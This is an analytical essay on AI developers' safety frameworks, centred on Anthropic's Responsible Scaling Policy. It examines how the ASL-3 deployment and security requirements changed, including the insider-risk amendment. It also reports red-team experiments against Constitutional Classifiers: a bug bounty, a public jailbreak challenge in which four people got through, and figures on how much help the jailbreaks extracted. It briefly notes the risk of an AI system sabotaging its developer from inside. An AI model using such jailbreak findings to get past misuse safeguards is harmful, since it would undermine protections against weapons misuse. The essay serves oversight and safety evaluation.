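# Safety framework requirements that led AI developers to build new safeguards

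## Required safeguards and the charge that they get lowered

A safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on which dangerous model abilities would require it to add protections and what those protections must achieve. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, began publishing these policies in 2023. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) that September. OpenAI soon adopted a broadly similar policy, called the Preparedness Framework, as did Google DeepMind with its own. Legislators in California, New York and the European Union have since started requiring developers to publish a framework of some kind, but the companies chose their own thresholds and safeguards.

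Critics of these policies say that when a requirement turns out to be hard to meet, the developer lowers it. Defenders cite cases in which a developer seems to have built the safeguards instead. The main ones are the filters against weapons misuse and the security upgrades that Anthropic put in place in 2025, and the safeguards that OpenAI built for its most capable models. Whether these cases answer the complaint depends a good deal on how the rules work.

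### How a conditional commitment works

The non-profit METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, developed the general design. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) uses bioweapons as an example. If a language model could guide a would-be terrorist through the laboratory steps, its developer would need a way to stop users from getting that help, and security good enough to prevent any malicious actor from stealing the model and running it elsewhere. If the developer cannot stop the misuse, it should not deploy the model, even to its own staff. If it cannot prevent the theft, it should secure the model as well as it can and develop no more models with that ability until its security is good enough.

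A conditional commitment consists of a capability threshold (a described level of dangerous ability), the required safeguards that the developer must have in place for any model at or above it, and a consequence if they are not ready. The consequence distinguishes it from an ordinary goal, which a company can miss by a year with little effect. If the required safeguards are late, the product is delayed.

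Anthropic organized its commitments into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens. In the 2023 version, ASL-1 covered systems with no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a program that only plays chess. ASL-2 covered the chatbots of the day, which could produce some weapons-related information, but none that was both reliable and better than what a search engine finds. ASL-3 covered models that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines, or that show low-level autonomy. Anthropic left ASL-4 and higher to be defined later.

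The most important threshold here is CBRN-3, named for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a model reaches CBRN-3 if it can significantly help people with a basic science or engineering background to obtain, produce or deploy such a weapon. The help is measured against what the same people could do with the online resources of 2023, given funding and up to a year but no specialist knowledge at the start. Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote that this comparison is hard to make in practice. The policy partly allows for that by requiring the company to raise its safeguards as soon as it cannot show that a model is well below the threshold, even without proof that the model has reached it. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 as its first model under ASL-3 protections. Its report *Activating ASL3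 Protections* presents the step as a precaution, since the company had not yet determined whether the model needed them.

A model at CBRN-3 must meet both parts of the ASL-3 Standard. One part, the Deployment Standard, protects against misuse, in which someone with ordinary access to the model tries to get its help with a weapon. Developers train their models to refuse such requests, but users can defeat this training with a jailbreak, a prompting technique that gets a model to answer what its safeguards should block. The most worrying kind is the universal jailbreak, which Anthropic defines as one that extracts detailed and accurate answers to most questions within a domain. Building a weapon takes a long chain of such answers, so a jailbreak that extracts one commonly available fact, such as the chemical formula of sarin, helps an attacker very little. To defend against universal jailbreaks,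 Anthropic set up classifier guards, separate models that read inputs and outputs as they occur and block a narrow class of harmful content. The company tests how well they work by red-teaming, in which people or programs try to defeat the safeguards.

The Security Standard protects against theft of the model weights, the trained numbers that make up a model. Whoever copies them can run the model on other machines without any of the developer's filters, so even excellent classifier guards are worth little once the weights leak. The standard covers criminal hackers, terrorist groups, corporate spies and employees who have no access to the systems that process the weights. It does not cover states that target Anthropic in particular, or the ten or so private groups with comparable means. (Anthropic narrowed the part about insiders in the same month in which it first applied the standard.)

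If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready, Anthropic could first use interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking the model's responses, switching to a weaker model in one domain, or keeping the weights on an isolated network. If those measures were not enough, it would withdraw the model or, if the gap was in security, delete the weights. It would also pause training of any model at least as capable as the one it could not yet secure. Anthropic expected to need the harsher steps only rarely.

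### The charge

Critics of the frameworks point out that the developer writes the rules, judges its own compliance and can change the text. It also bears the cost of complying, since delaying a model loses revenue and gives competitors an opening. So when a requirement proves hard to meet, the company can revise it instead, and it will nearly always have a respectable reason, because the science does change and early drafts do contain mistakes. On this view, a framework only binds a developer to do what it would have done anyway, so outsiders can learn very little from a record of good compliance.

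The premises of this charge are true of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). In version 2.2, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, made the final decision on whether a model was safely below a threshold and whether the safeguards were sufficient. They also proposed changes to the policy, which the board approved in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body. The company had to publish each new version before it took effect. About once a year, an outside reviewer would check whether Anthropic had followed its procedures, but not whether the outcomes were good.

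A footnote also allowed Anthropic to lower the required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections, and so put the world at serious risk. The company reasoned that its own addition to the risk would then be small. If it lowered them, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. In the first version of the policy, Anthropic (2023) had described a narrower exception, for an extreme emergency such as a rogue state scaling recklessly toward catastrophe. But METR had recommended something close to the broader clause in 2023, so Anthropic did not invent the idea after its rules became restrictive.

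An episode from the policy's first year shows how hard it can be to tell whether a change weakens a requirement or fixes it. The 2023 version called for evaluations every three months. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) reports that it finished a round in 2024 three days late, and that the next version of the policy extended the interval to six months. The company said the shorter interval had led to rushed, lower-quality tests. That may well be right, but the change also fits the critics' description of a missed target followed by an easier one. The stakes were low, and Anthropic reported the lapse itself when few outsiders could have caught it, but readers can't tell from the text alone which description is better.

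A developer can also avoid a requirement without changing its wording. If crossing a threshold would place heavy demands on the developer, the people who assess the model have a reason to conclude that it falls below the threshold. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR pitch these policies in 2023 and later worked on Anthropic's, describes this incentive in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He writes that he felt this pressure over the levels above ASL-3, though he does not think the company made unreasonable decisions.

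### The forcing-function claim

Defenders of the frameworks argue that public requirements make companies build safeguards they otherwise would not. Teams in a large company have different priorities, and a safeguard that needs work from all of them can easily be put off in favour of the next product. Once the company has publicly made that safeguard a condition of launch, the people who want to launch the product need the safeguard too.

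METR argued in 2023 that a developer that adopts a safety framework commits itself to succeeding at protective measures if it wants to keep scaling up dangerous capabilities. Anthropic described an incentive to solve safety problems "as a way to unlock further scaling", and warned that complying with ASL-3 in time would take intense research and engineering. It also hoped that rivals would adopt the same standard and compete to solve safety problems.

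This effect inside a company is usually called a forcing function, an arrangement that pushes people to do something they might otherwise put off. The phrase comes from accounts that Karnofsky and Anthropic published in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the policy. METR did not use it in its 2023 pitch. According to Karnofsky, a company would work hard to avoid the embarrassment of falling short of a standard it had publicly tied to safety, and the idea never depended on ironclad commitments. Anthropic (2026) instead emphasizes internal priorities, saying that requiring important safeguards for training and launching models would make their importance clear to a growing staff. Both say this worked for ASL-3.

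Karnofsky's recollection calls for some caution because he was defending a policy change he had led. He had also disclosed in *We're Not Ready* (2023) that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in the company through her. And the 2023 documents emphasized pausing more than shame. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic committed to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its safety procedures fell behind, and Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* calls that commitment perhaps the most notable part of the policy. A reader at the time could fairly have concluded that the threat of a pause would force the safety work. But METR's escape clause also dates from 2023, so Karnofsky did not invent the softer reading afterwards.

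The threat of a pause loses its force once a company can easily rewrite the rule that imposes it. Fear of embarrassment can still motivate a company when the rule has exceptions, but only if lowering the rule is embarrassing too. If staff and outsiders treat every revision as routine, a company can avoid the shame of missing a target by lowering it. Both sides could also be right about the same policy, since a requirement could drive a year of hard work and the developer could still weaken the requirement at the end.

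### Held, met, caused

Three questions help separate these possibilities. Did the developer weaken the substance of the requirement between setting it and applying it? Does evidence show that the safeguards met the requirement? Without the requirement, would the safeguards have been weaker, come later, or not existed at all?

An invented example shows that whether a requirement held, whether it was met, and whether it caused new safeguards are separate questions. A developer promises in January that it will release no model with weapons expertise until outside experts have attacked it for 500 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. By autumn the experts keep breaking through at around hour 200, so the company lowers the figure to 150, passes, and truthfully announces that it has met its requirement. Another developer promises that criminal hackers will be unlikely to steal its weights,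 and it never changes that promise. But it publishes a statement of compliance with no tests or audit behind it, so nobody outside the company can show that the requirement was met. If this developer's biggest customer had already demanded the same security in a contract, the promise may not have led to any new safeguards, even if an audit later turned out well.

It can be hard to decide whether a developer met its requirement, even with the test results. For the ASL-3 Deployment Standard, red-teaming has to show that realistic attackers are "highly unlikely" to get consistent help that greatly increases their ability to cause catastrophe. Anthropic notes that the standard does not specify a number of hours, a level of access or a pass mark for this criterion. It gives no pass mark because a sensible one depends on how quickly the company can spot and fix jailbreaks. As a result, much of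 the decision about whether the requirement was met rests on the company's own judgement.

The evidence is stronger for some of the three questions than for others. Anyone can compare the dated versions of a policy to see whether a requirement held, and Anthropic published eight versions of the RSP between September 2023 and May 2026. Red-team experiments, outside tests and operating records can show whether misuse safeguards work. The evidence on security is mostly the companies' own descriptions, which they keep general because details would help thieves. To judge whether a framework caused a safeguard, one has to rely on insiders' testimony and on comparisons, for instance with safeguards that no framework required.

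Most of this material comes from the developers. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a central document for the ASL-3 case, is Anthropic's account of how it implemented its own standard. The internal Safeguards Reports that the RSP called for had to make "an affirmative case" that the company had satisfied the requirements, so they are arguments by an interested party. Such arguments can still be good evidence, especially where they include results that outsiders can check or admissions that reflect badly on the company, such as the late evaluations of 2024. A bare assurance that the safeguards are adequate should count for much less.

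## What the ASL-3 requirement said before and when it applied

Anthropic published four versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy before it first applied the ASL-3 Standard. Version 1.0 took effect in September 2023, version 2.0 in October 2024, version 2.1 on 31 March 2025 and version 2.2 on 14 May 2025. The company released Claude Opus 4 under the standard eight days later, on 22 May. Whether the requirement held therefore depends partly on which version the comparison starts from.

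### The 2023 rules and their replacement

The deployment rules in version 1.0 centred on a test in which world-class experts, working with prompt engineers, would attack the model with its refusal training and misuse detection in place. Anthropic could deploy the model only if the experts could not get information good enough to significantly enable catastrophic misuse. The company expected the test to take specialists in each threat, rather than students or generalists, at least "many dozens of hours" per topic. The topics had to include cyberattacks as well as extreme CBRN risks. If customers could fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on their own data, the experts had to attack fine-tuned versions too.

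The security rules were meant to make hackers, terrorist groups and industrial spies unlikely to steal the weights, and states unable to steal them "without significant expense". To guard against insider threats, Anthropic promised multi-party controls, which require more than one person to approve a sensitive action, and a permanent in-house team to test for such threats. It predicted that the ASL-3 requirements would be "difficult, binding constraints" and might start to matter within a year or two.

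Anthropic replaced most of this detail in October 2024. In the changelog to version 2.0, it called the new safeguard requirements "less prescriptive and more outcome-focused" and said it wanted room to adapt as its understanding of the risks improved.

| | Version 1.0 (September 2023) | Versions 2.0 and 2.1 (October 2024, March 2025) | Version 2.2 (14 May 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | World-class experts fail to get information that significantly enables catastrophic misuse, after at least many dozens of hours per topic | Realistic attackers are highly unlikely to get consistent help that greatly increases their ability to cause catastrophe; no set hours | Unchanged |
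| Kinds of misuse | At least CBRN and cyberattacks | CBRN; cyberattacks only under continuing assessment | Unchanged |
| Criminals, terrorists, corporate spies | Unlikely to steal the weights | Anthropic is "highly protected" against them | Unchanged |
| States | Cannot steal the weights without significant expense | Covered only if they use broad, untargeted techniques | Unchanged |
| Insiders | Multi-party controls and tests for insider threats | Most insider risk covered; highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders excluded | Covered only if they lack access to systems that process the weights |

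Several of the 2024 changes weakened the requirement. In 2023 Anthropic had promised to make theft expensive for any state, but in 2024 it promised nothing against a state that targets Anthropic in particular. Its changelog describes the new list of attackers as a clarification of who was in and out of scope. Anthropic's reason was that a model at this level should not add much to what such a state can already do. That is plausible for a model whose danger lies in helping beginners, but it is still an argument for a weaker requirement.

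In 2023, the security measures had to be in place before Anthropic trained an ASL-3 model, and the company would stop a training run if a warning sign appeared partway through. Version 2.0 also allowed the company to add ASL-3 protection after finding that a finished model needed it, using interim measures until then. Early signs that a model could copy itself and survive on its own no longer triggered ASL-3, but became a checkpoint that called for more testing and faster preparation.

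Version 2.0 also added some demands. Anthropic had to plan for well-known outside experts to test its security independently, and it expected to need roughly 5 to 10 per cent of its employees on security and related work. This version also introduced the Safeguards Reports. The change from "world-class experts" to realistic attackers has some justification, since the purpose is to stop the people who would actually try to build a weapon. But it makes the test easier to pass, because a jailbreak that only the best experts can find no longer counts so clearly as a failure.

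The policy texts don't show whether Anthropic loosened the rules because they had become hard to meet. On the day version 2.0 took effect, Anthropic also published non-binding plans for its ASL-3 safeguards, including real-time classifiers and tighter control over access to the weights, so it had a fairly clear idea by then of what it could build. A critic could argue that it wrote the standard to fit the plans, and a defender could argue the reverse. Either way, Anthropic made these changes seven months before the launch.

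### The seven criteria for deployment

Version 2.0 introduced the wording that Anthropic later applied to Opus 4. Under the Deployment Standard, the safeguards must make the company "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question". To show this, Anthropic has to meet seven criteria:

1. It makes a compelling case that it has mapped the threats, and the routes to catastrophic misuse, well enough. It also commits to revising the map.
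2. It builds several layers of defence, so that one can catch what another misses.
3. Its red-teaming shows that attackers with realistic access and resources are highly unlikely to get consistent help that greatly increases their ability to cause catastrophe, compared with other available tools.
4. It can find and fix jailbreaks quickly enough that the system as a whole does not meaningfully help an attacker.
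5. It specifies in advance what evidence would show that the risk is within the accepted range, and it reviews the system regularly.
6. It sets rules for giving trusted users a version with reduced safeguards, and shows that other controls give the same assurance for them.
7. It documents how the model will meet these criteria when it runs on a partner company's systems.

The same seven appear, word for word, in versions 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, so the company did not edit this half of the standard as the launch approached. But "compelling", "highly unlikely" and "quickly enough" are open to interpretation, and Anthropic decided what they meant.

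### What Anthropic took "robust" to mean

In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), Anthropic acknowledged that the standard could reasonably be interpreted in several ways. Under its own interpretation, the company had to identify the "most salient and high-likelihood paths" by which AI could help individuals get and use CBRN weapons, and put significant obstacles on those paths.

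Anthropic defended this reading partly by arguing that a numerical target was not feasible, because nobody has real-world statistics on how often AI helps people build such weapons or how much damage would follow. It also cited the purpose of the commitment. When Anthropic made it, almost anyone could find and use a universal jailbreak, and this was by far the clearest route to catastrophic misuse. Anthropic said it had committed to solving the technical problem of making this no longer true.

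The report describes two stricter readings of the requirement, both of which Anthropic rejected. Under the first, Anthropic would have to guard against every path to harm, including unlikely ones that might be far harder to block. Under the second, its safeguards would have to be 100 per cent effective against the threats it had identified. But the criteria on monitoring and on fixing jailbreaks are based on the assumption that some attacks will get through, and the RSP as a whole calls for "proportional" and "iterative" management of risk. Anthropic added that the burden of extremely restrictive measures could outweigh their benefits and that they could take effort away from its other safety work.

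The case against demanding perfection is convincing, since a rule about fixing jailbreaks quickly would have little point if the standard allowed none. But this does much less to support "significant obstacles" as the right target, because a standard can be stricter than that without requiring perfection. The third criterion is one example. Under it, attackers must be "highly unlikely" to get consistent help, while a significant obstacle can still leave a determined attacker a fair chance. Anthropic kept this criterion, and an appendix lists the red-team evidence offered for it, but the report's main argument uses the more lenient target.

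Neither the 2023 nor the 2024 rules for ASL-3 deployment mention universal jailbreaks. The closest wording is a 2024 reference to attackers who "consistently" elicit information and a similar 2023 reference to how often attackers succeed. A reader of these texts would have expected a test of whether experts could get dangerous help by any method, although universal jailbreaks are a sensible main concern.

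In its main analysis, Anthropic assumes a path in which a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. It provisionally leaves out cases in which someone gets a good plan in a short exchange and then carries it out without the model. Anthropic says its protection is weaker when a small amount of help is enough, or when an attacker pursues CBRN weapons in a way it did not study. It considers these threats less likely, though it is uncertain, and concludes that the standard, as it reads it, does not require strong assurance against them.

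In the report, Anthropic expected that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on one day in every five to ten, or less. That would be a serious obstacle for an attacker who needs steady advice over several months, particularly if each jailbreak also made the answers worse. But an attacker who could get everything in one long session would only have to wait a week or so. If Anthropic is wrong about how much guidance an attacker needs, "significant obstacles" on the main path could leave quite a large gap.

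Outsiders cannot properly check this assumption. Anthropic consulted Deloitte, the biosecurity organization SecureBio and other experts, but it kept the details of its threat models and the evidence on partner companies' systems internal. The threat models are its evidence for the first criterion, which the rest of the argument depends on. There are good reasons not to publish a list of the most promising ways to build a weapon, but the public has to take Anthropic's word that the criterion is met.

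The evidence on the fifth criterion, monitoring, is also thin, this time because Anthropic's list of what it would watch has almost no figures to mark the edge of the "accepted risk range", apart from the estimate of one day in five to ten. The list includes public jailbreaks, leaked credentials and the number of active testers in its bounty programme. If something changed that could seriously weaken Anthropic's case, the Responsible Scaling Officer would investigate and take corrective action within 30 days. Anthropic describes the possible responses as examples, not commitments.

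Anthropic applied the third criterion strictly. The criterion compares the model's help with "other available tools", which by 2025 could have included rival chatbots, but Anthropic measured harm against the tools that attackers had in 2023. It had taken the same position in version 1.0, where it wrote that the danger of other companies' models does not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous.

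Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing its interpretation of "robust" together with the alternatives, since it could have announced compliance without explaining what it took the word to mean. It would have deserved more if it had published the interpretation before the test results, because a developer that defines "robust" in the same document that reports how its safeguards performed has not given readers a standard set in advance to check them against.

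### The insider amendment

The Security Standard did change just before the launch. Versions 2.0 and 2.1 covered threats from employees. In a footnote to version 2.1, Anthropic promised controls to mitigate "most insider risk" and excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. In version 2.2, Anthropic promised to mitigate only "basic insider risk", defined as risk from people without persistent or time-limited access to systems that process model weights. It excluded anyone who has persistent access or can request temporary access as a "sophisticated insider".

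The word "sophisticated" is misleading here, because the definition concerns a person's access, not their skill or foreign backing. For example, an engineer who can request a day's access to machines that run the model might decide to copy the weights and sell them. Under version 2.1, this was an ordinary insider risk, which Anthropic had promised to control in most cases, but the standard no longer covers it under version 2.2.

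The two definitions also overlap, because an employee who has no access but could request it counts as a basic insider under one and a sophisticated insider under the other. This may be careless drafting, but it affects the size of the exclusion. In its October 2024 plans, Anthropic said it would remove permanent high-privilege access to the weights and grant temporary access on request, with a justification and a colleague's approval. If it carried out that plan, employees who work with the weights would normally do so through temporary access, and the exclusion would cover them.

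In its changelog, Anthropic defended the change separately for each of the two capability thresholds that require ASL-3 security. For CBRN-3, it said the danger comes from many users having access to an unguarded model. It argued that this is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft, so the relatively few employees who might be capable of theft do not change the risk much. For AI R&D-4, which covers models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, it said the main danger is that the AI system itself sabotages the company from inside, which does not depend on anyone stealing the weights.

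If theft adds as little to the risk as the argument about CBRN-3 claims, it is hard to see why the same policy requires a Security Standard at this threshold at all. The number of employees who could steal the model also matters less than what happens if one of them does. The Anthropic safeguards report of the same month lists as a threat a thief who makes a version without safeguards relatively widely available. Anthropic thought this unlikely, partly because stealing the weights would be so difficult and partly because it expected to notice the leaked model and act to shut it down. The first reason is weaker once the standard doesn't cover theft by the employees with the best opportunity.

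Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, criticized the amendment in May 2025, pointing out that nobody outside Anthropic knows how many employees it covers. Anthropic referred to a relatively small number of people who might be capable of theft, but the footnote excludes a different group: everyone who has access or can request it. The two groups could differ by a few dozen people or by most of the technical staff.

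Greenblatt also objected that hackers often work through insiders, for instance by taking over an employee's account. Version 2.2 still covers criminal groups and corporate spies, and on a natural reading this includes cases where they use a stolen login. But defending against a thief with an engineer's login is largely the same as defending against a dishonest engineer, since both depend on limiting what one account can take. If Anthropic is highly protected against such groups, it should therefore already have much of the insider protection that it removed from the standard. Otherwise, its defence against outsiders may be weaker than the list of covered attackers suggests.

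His most serious point is that Anthropic may have been out of compliance before it made the change. That would be true only if a model needed the ASL-3 Security Standard while version 2.1 was still in force, and Anthropic's controls fell short of "most insider risk" without adequate interim measures. No public evidence establishes either condition. Anthropic wrote at the launch that it would continue to improve its "mitigations against more sophisticated insider threats", which could mean that it had not finished this work or that it had met the old wording and meant to go further.

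The timing of the change is harder to explain innocently than its content. Anthropic's reasons concern the general nature of the threats, and the changelog cites no new finding about them. Anthropic could have made the same argument about CBRN-3 in October 2024, when it wrote the standard, or in March 2025, when it revised the policy but left this footnote alone. Instead, it made the change eight days before it first had to meet the standard. On its updates page, Anthropic called this "a minor revision". The effect on the risk may have been minor, but to show that, the company would have to say roughly how many people it had excluded.

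### The promise to define ASL-4

A separate dispute concerns a commitment about ASL-4 in version 1.0 of the policy, from 2023. Anthropic committed to define the capabilities that would make a model ASL-4, and the tests for their warning signs, before it first trained an ASL-3 model. It listed this among the ASL-3 containment measures, so ASL-3 originally required it. The idea was that a company approaching one level should already know how to recognize the next. In its announcement of the policy, Anthropic went further and committed to writing the ASL-4 safety measures before it reached ASL-3.

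Garrison Lovely, a journalist who covers AI, argued in May 2025 that Anthropic had quietly gone back on this promise by releasing its first ASL-3 model without meeting it. Anthropic responds that it had already retired the promise in version 2.1. It wrote in the changelog that it had "decided not to maintain" the commitment because dangerous capabilities do not naturally come in discrete levels and the old approach would add unnecessary complexity. It promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

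Anthropic disclosed the change two months before the launch but did not make it easy to notice. The summary of version 2.1 on its updates page mentions the new promise but not the one it replaced. The earlier history is less clear. In version 2.0, Anthropic still said it would add the ASL-4 thresholds and test any model past the ASL-3 thresholds against them before deploying it. This moved the deadline from training to deployment, but that version's changelog does not list the change.

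Lovely's complaint is strongest on the safeguards. When Opus 4 came out, Anthropic expected that a model able to substantially help a state weapons programme would need ASL-4 protections, but it had not yet specified them. The complaint is weaker on the definition of dangerous capabilities, because version 2.1 had added a threshold for such a model, called CBRN-4. Anthropic also reported that it had ruled out the need for protections beyond ASL-3 for Opus 4. It had broken the 2023 promise in its original form, but had done a fair part of the work the promise was meant to ensure.

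### A standard applied as a precaution

Anthropic could also have avoided the ASL-3 requirement by concluding that Opus 4 was safely below the threshold, as it had for its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Outsiders would have found that conclusion hard to dispute. Instead, Anthropic applied the standard before it had determined whether Opus 4 reached the threshold. It said it wanted to develop and refine the protections before they became necessary, and that it might remove or adjust them if the model turned out to be below the threshold.

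Calling the decision a precaution slightly overstates how free the choice was, because the RSP requires ASL-3 whenever the company cannot show that a model is well below the threshold. A company that has not settled whether a model reaches the threshold is close to that situation, and perhaps already in it. But the people who assessed the model could have persuaded themselves that it clearly fell short. That they did not is evidence that the requirement held.

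### Which half held

The wording of the deployment half stayed the same from October 2024 until Anthropic applied it, which the company did without waiting for proof that it had to. The record since 2023 is less favourable. By May 2025, Anthropic's testers had found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, so it is not obvious that Opus 4 would have passed the 2023 test, which required that experts fail to get past its safeguards. It might have passed, because many of those jailbreaks made the model's answers much worse and the 2023 rules also allowed for patching. The greater weakness is that Anthropic chose a lenient reading of "robust" and published that reading only with the results.

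From version 2.0 onwards, Anthropic kept the security requirement for strong protection against criminals, terrorists and corporate spies, which is most of what the standard is for. But it narrowed the requirement on insiders in the same month it had to meet it, for a reason it could just as well have given a year earlier. The change may have made little difference to the risk, and nobody has shown that Anthropic breached the older wording. Still, it is a clear case of what critics of these frameworks predict, and it weakens any claim that Anthropic built its ASL-3 security to a standard it had not changed.

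## Red-team experiments on the misuse classifiers

Most of Anthropic's published red-team evidence for the Deployment Standard comes from experiments on Constitutional Classifiers, the classifier guards it designed. Anthropic ran and graded these experiments, but outsiders carried out most of the attacks, and several of the results were unfavorable to the classifiers.

### How the classifiers work

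*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the method and presents it as part of Anthropic's work on its RSP commitments. The method starts with a constitution, a written list of the kinds of content that the classifiers should block or allow. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic used three categories: prohibited uses, clearly permissible uses, and uses that could be legitimate but also bear on its threat models. A published example about chemical weapons lists explaining high-school chemistry as harmless and purifying restricted chemicals as harmful. Without the harmless categories, the classifiers would block too many ordinary questions.

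The researchers then generate training examples from the constitution. A language model without refusal training writes questions in each category and then answers them. The researchers translate and paraphrase these examples and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the classifiers learn to recognize harmful content in many forms. They also prompt a model to invent new attacks, and they add harmless text from contractors. To cover a new threat, they can edit the constitution and generate new examples instead of collecting them by hand.

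They fine-tune two language models on this data. One, the input classifier, checks what the user sends. The other, the output classifier, checks the main model's answer while it is being produced. After each token (a word or part of a word), the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the answer off, so the user may see the start but not the rest.

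The output classifier is harder to train, because each example has one label for the whole text but the classifier has to make an estimate at every token. Sharma and colleagues train it to minimize

L = λ · L_NTP + Σ L_BCE(y, p_k), summed over k = 1, …, T

where T is the number of tokens in the text, y is 1 if the text is harmful and 0 if not, and p_k is the classifier's estimate after the first k tokens. L_BCE (binary cross-entropy) is a penalty that grows as p_k moves away from the correct label, so training rewards the classifier for recognizing harmful text early. L_NTP is the usual penalty for predicting the next token badly. It has weight λ and helps to stop the classifier from fitting its examples too closely. During training, the researchers gradually replace p_k with the highest estimate so far. This matches how the system works in use, where one high estimate ends the answer whatever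 would have come next.

Lowering the threshold makes the classifiers block more attacks but also more harmless answers. A robustness figure therefore means little without the same system's false-positive rate.

### The invited red-teamers

The first large test was a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. The researchers invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 took an active part over two months. Participants tried to make a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten questions about CBRN weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417, so their headline figure of over 3,000 hours is the low end of the range. They add that the estimate may still be too high, since it depends partly on hours that participants reported themselves.

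An answer passed if it had at least half the detail of an answer from an unguarded model, one with neither refusal training nor classifiers. To measure detail, a language model wrote a rubric for each question listing the key points that recur in unguarded answers, and another model counted how many of these points an answer contained.

Participants submitted 113 reports, and none answered all ten questions at this level. Nine reports answered more than six. When the researchers required answers as detailed as the unguarded model's, no report answered more than five questions, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports. Successful reports per question ranged from four for the hardest to over 30 for the easiest.

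One report at first seemed to contain answers to all ten questions. The researchers traced this to a fault in the surrounding software, which let through up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer, and they did not count it as a failure of the classifiers. That is reasonable in a study of classifiers, but the RSP covers the deployed system as a whole, and an attacker can use a leak from any part of it.

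A more serious qualification is that the prototype the red-teamers failed to break was far too strict to release. It refused about 44 per cent of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

The researchers therefore built a more practical version, with smaller classifiers, new thresholds and a longer list of harmless content, and trained it to block chemical-weapons questions. In automated tests, jailbreak prompts succeeded 86 per cent of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet with only its refusal training, and 4.4 per cent of the time with the classifiers added. The classifiers increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, though the rise was more noticeable for chemistry questions. When the researchers applied the same method to the broader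 CBRN constitution from the bounty programme, the false-positive rate was about 1.74 per cent.

Human attackers tested only the impractical filter, so the paper's evidence for the practical one comes from automated tests. Those tests included new jailbreaks, some designed to get past classifiers. But an automated test uses a fixed set of prompts, while a person who gets blocked can work out why and try something else.

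Sharma and colleagues also offer a simple model of how much partial protection helps. Suppose a weapon takes ten steps and an attacker has a 60 per cent chance of getting a detailed answer at each one, roughly what their most successful participant achieved. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers to all ten is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6 per cent. They call the model illustrative, and its assumption of independence is weak because an attacker can retry a failed step and a universal jailbreak that works on one step will probably work on the others.

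### The public challenge

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to break a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by classifiers for chemical-weapons questions. It reported the results in a web post with the same title as its paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Participants had to get the model to answer eight questions, and an automated grader showed them whether each answer was detailed enough. The 339 people who got past the first question spent a total of about 3,700 hours on the challenge. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did on the sixth and seventh.

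Anthropic judged that one of the four participants had found a universal jailbreak. It considered another's jailbreak borderline, partly because the participant had to change it substantially for some questions, and decided that the remaining two did not meet the contest's definition. According to Anthropic's safeguards report, each of the four needed at least an estimated 33 hours, with a mean of 50. Even after answering seven questions, each needed at least three more hours for the last one.

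The low rate of four successes among 339 people understates the chance that an attacker will get through, because one person can find a universal jailbreak and publish it for everyone else to copy. The mean of 50 hours includes only the people who finished within the week, so a typical skilled attacker would probably need longer.

The conditions favoured the attackers in two ways. The grader gave them quick feedback, whereas someone trying to build a weapon could often test an answer only by following it in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though it could have patched them in normal operation. The grader made some mistakes, but the company found that they changed the outcome of only 0.26 per cent of submissions.

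Finding a universal jailbreak took a week or more of skilled work, a large improvement on the time when almost anyone could find one. The result is less impressive by Anthropic's 2023 test, which required experts to fail even after many dozens of hours, because people succeeded in about fifty hours. Classifiers that resist for that long give a developer time to notice an attack, but they do not by themselves make success "highly unlikely" for a determined attacker.

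### How much help a jailbreak gives

Anthropic also argues that jailbreaks tend to make a model's answers worse, so an attacker who gets past the classifiers may still get little useful help. Its safeguards report supports this with rubric scores from the public challenge. The percentages and totals below are calculated from the report's figures.

| Question | Mean score of jailbreaks that passed | Passing score | Mean score of unguarded model | Jailbreak score as a share of unguarded score |
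|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 4.2 | 4 | 6.8 | 62% |
| 2 | 4.8 | 4 | 4.4 | 109% |
| 3 | 3.2 | 3 | 4.6 | 70% |
| 4 | 6.2 | 6 | 8.25 | 75% |
| 5 | 5.1 | 5 | 8.6 | 59% |
| 6 | 6.0 | 4 | 9.6 | 63% |
| 7 | 4.2 | 4 | 6.5 | 65% |
| 8 | 5.0 | 5 | 7.2 | 69% |
| Total | 38.7 | 35 | 55.95 | 69% |

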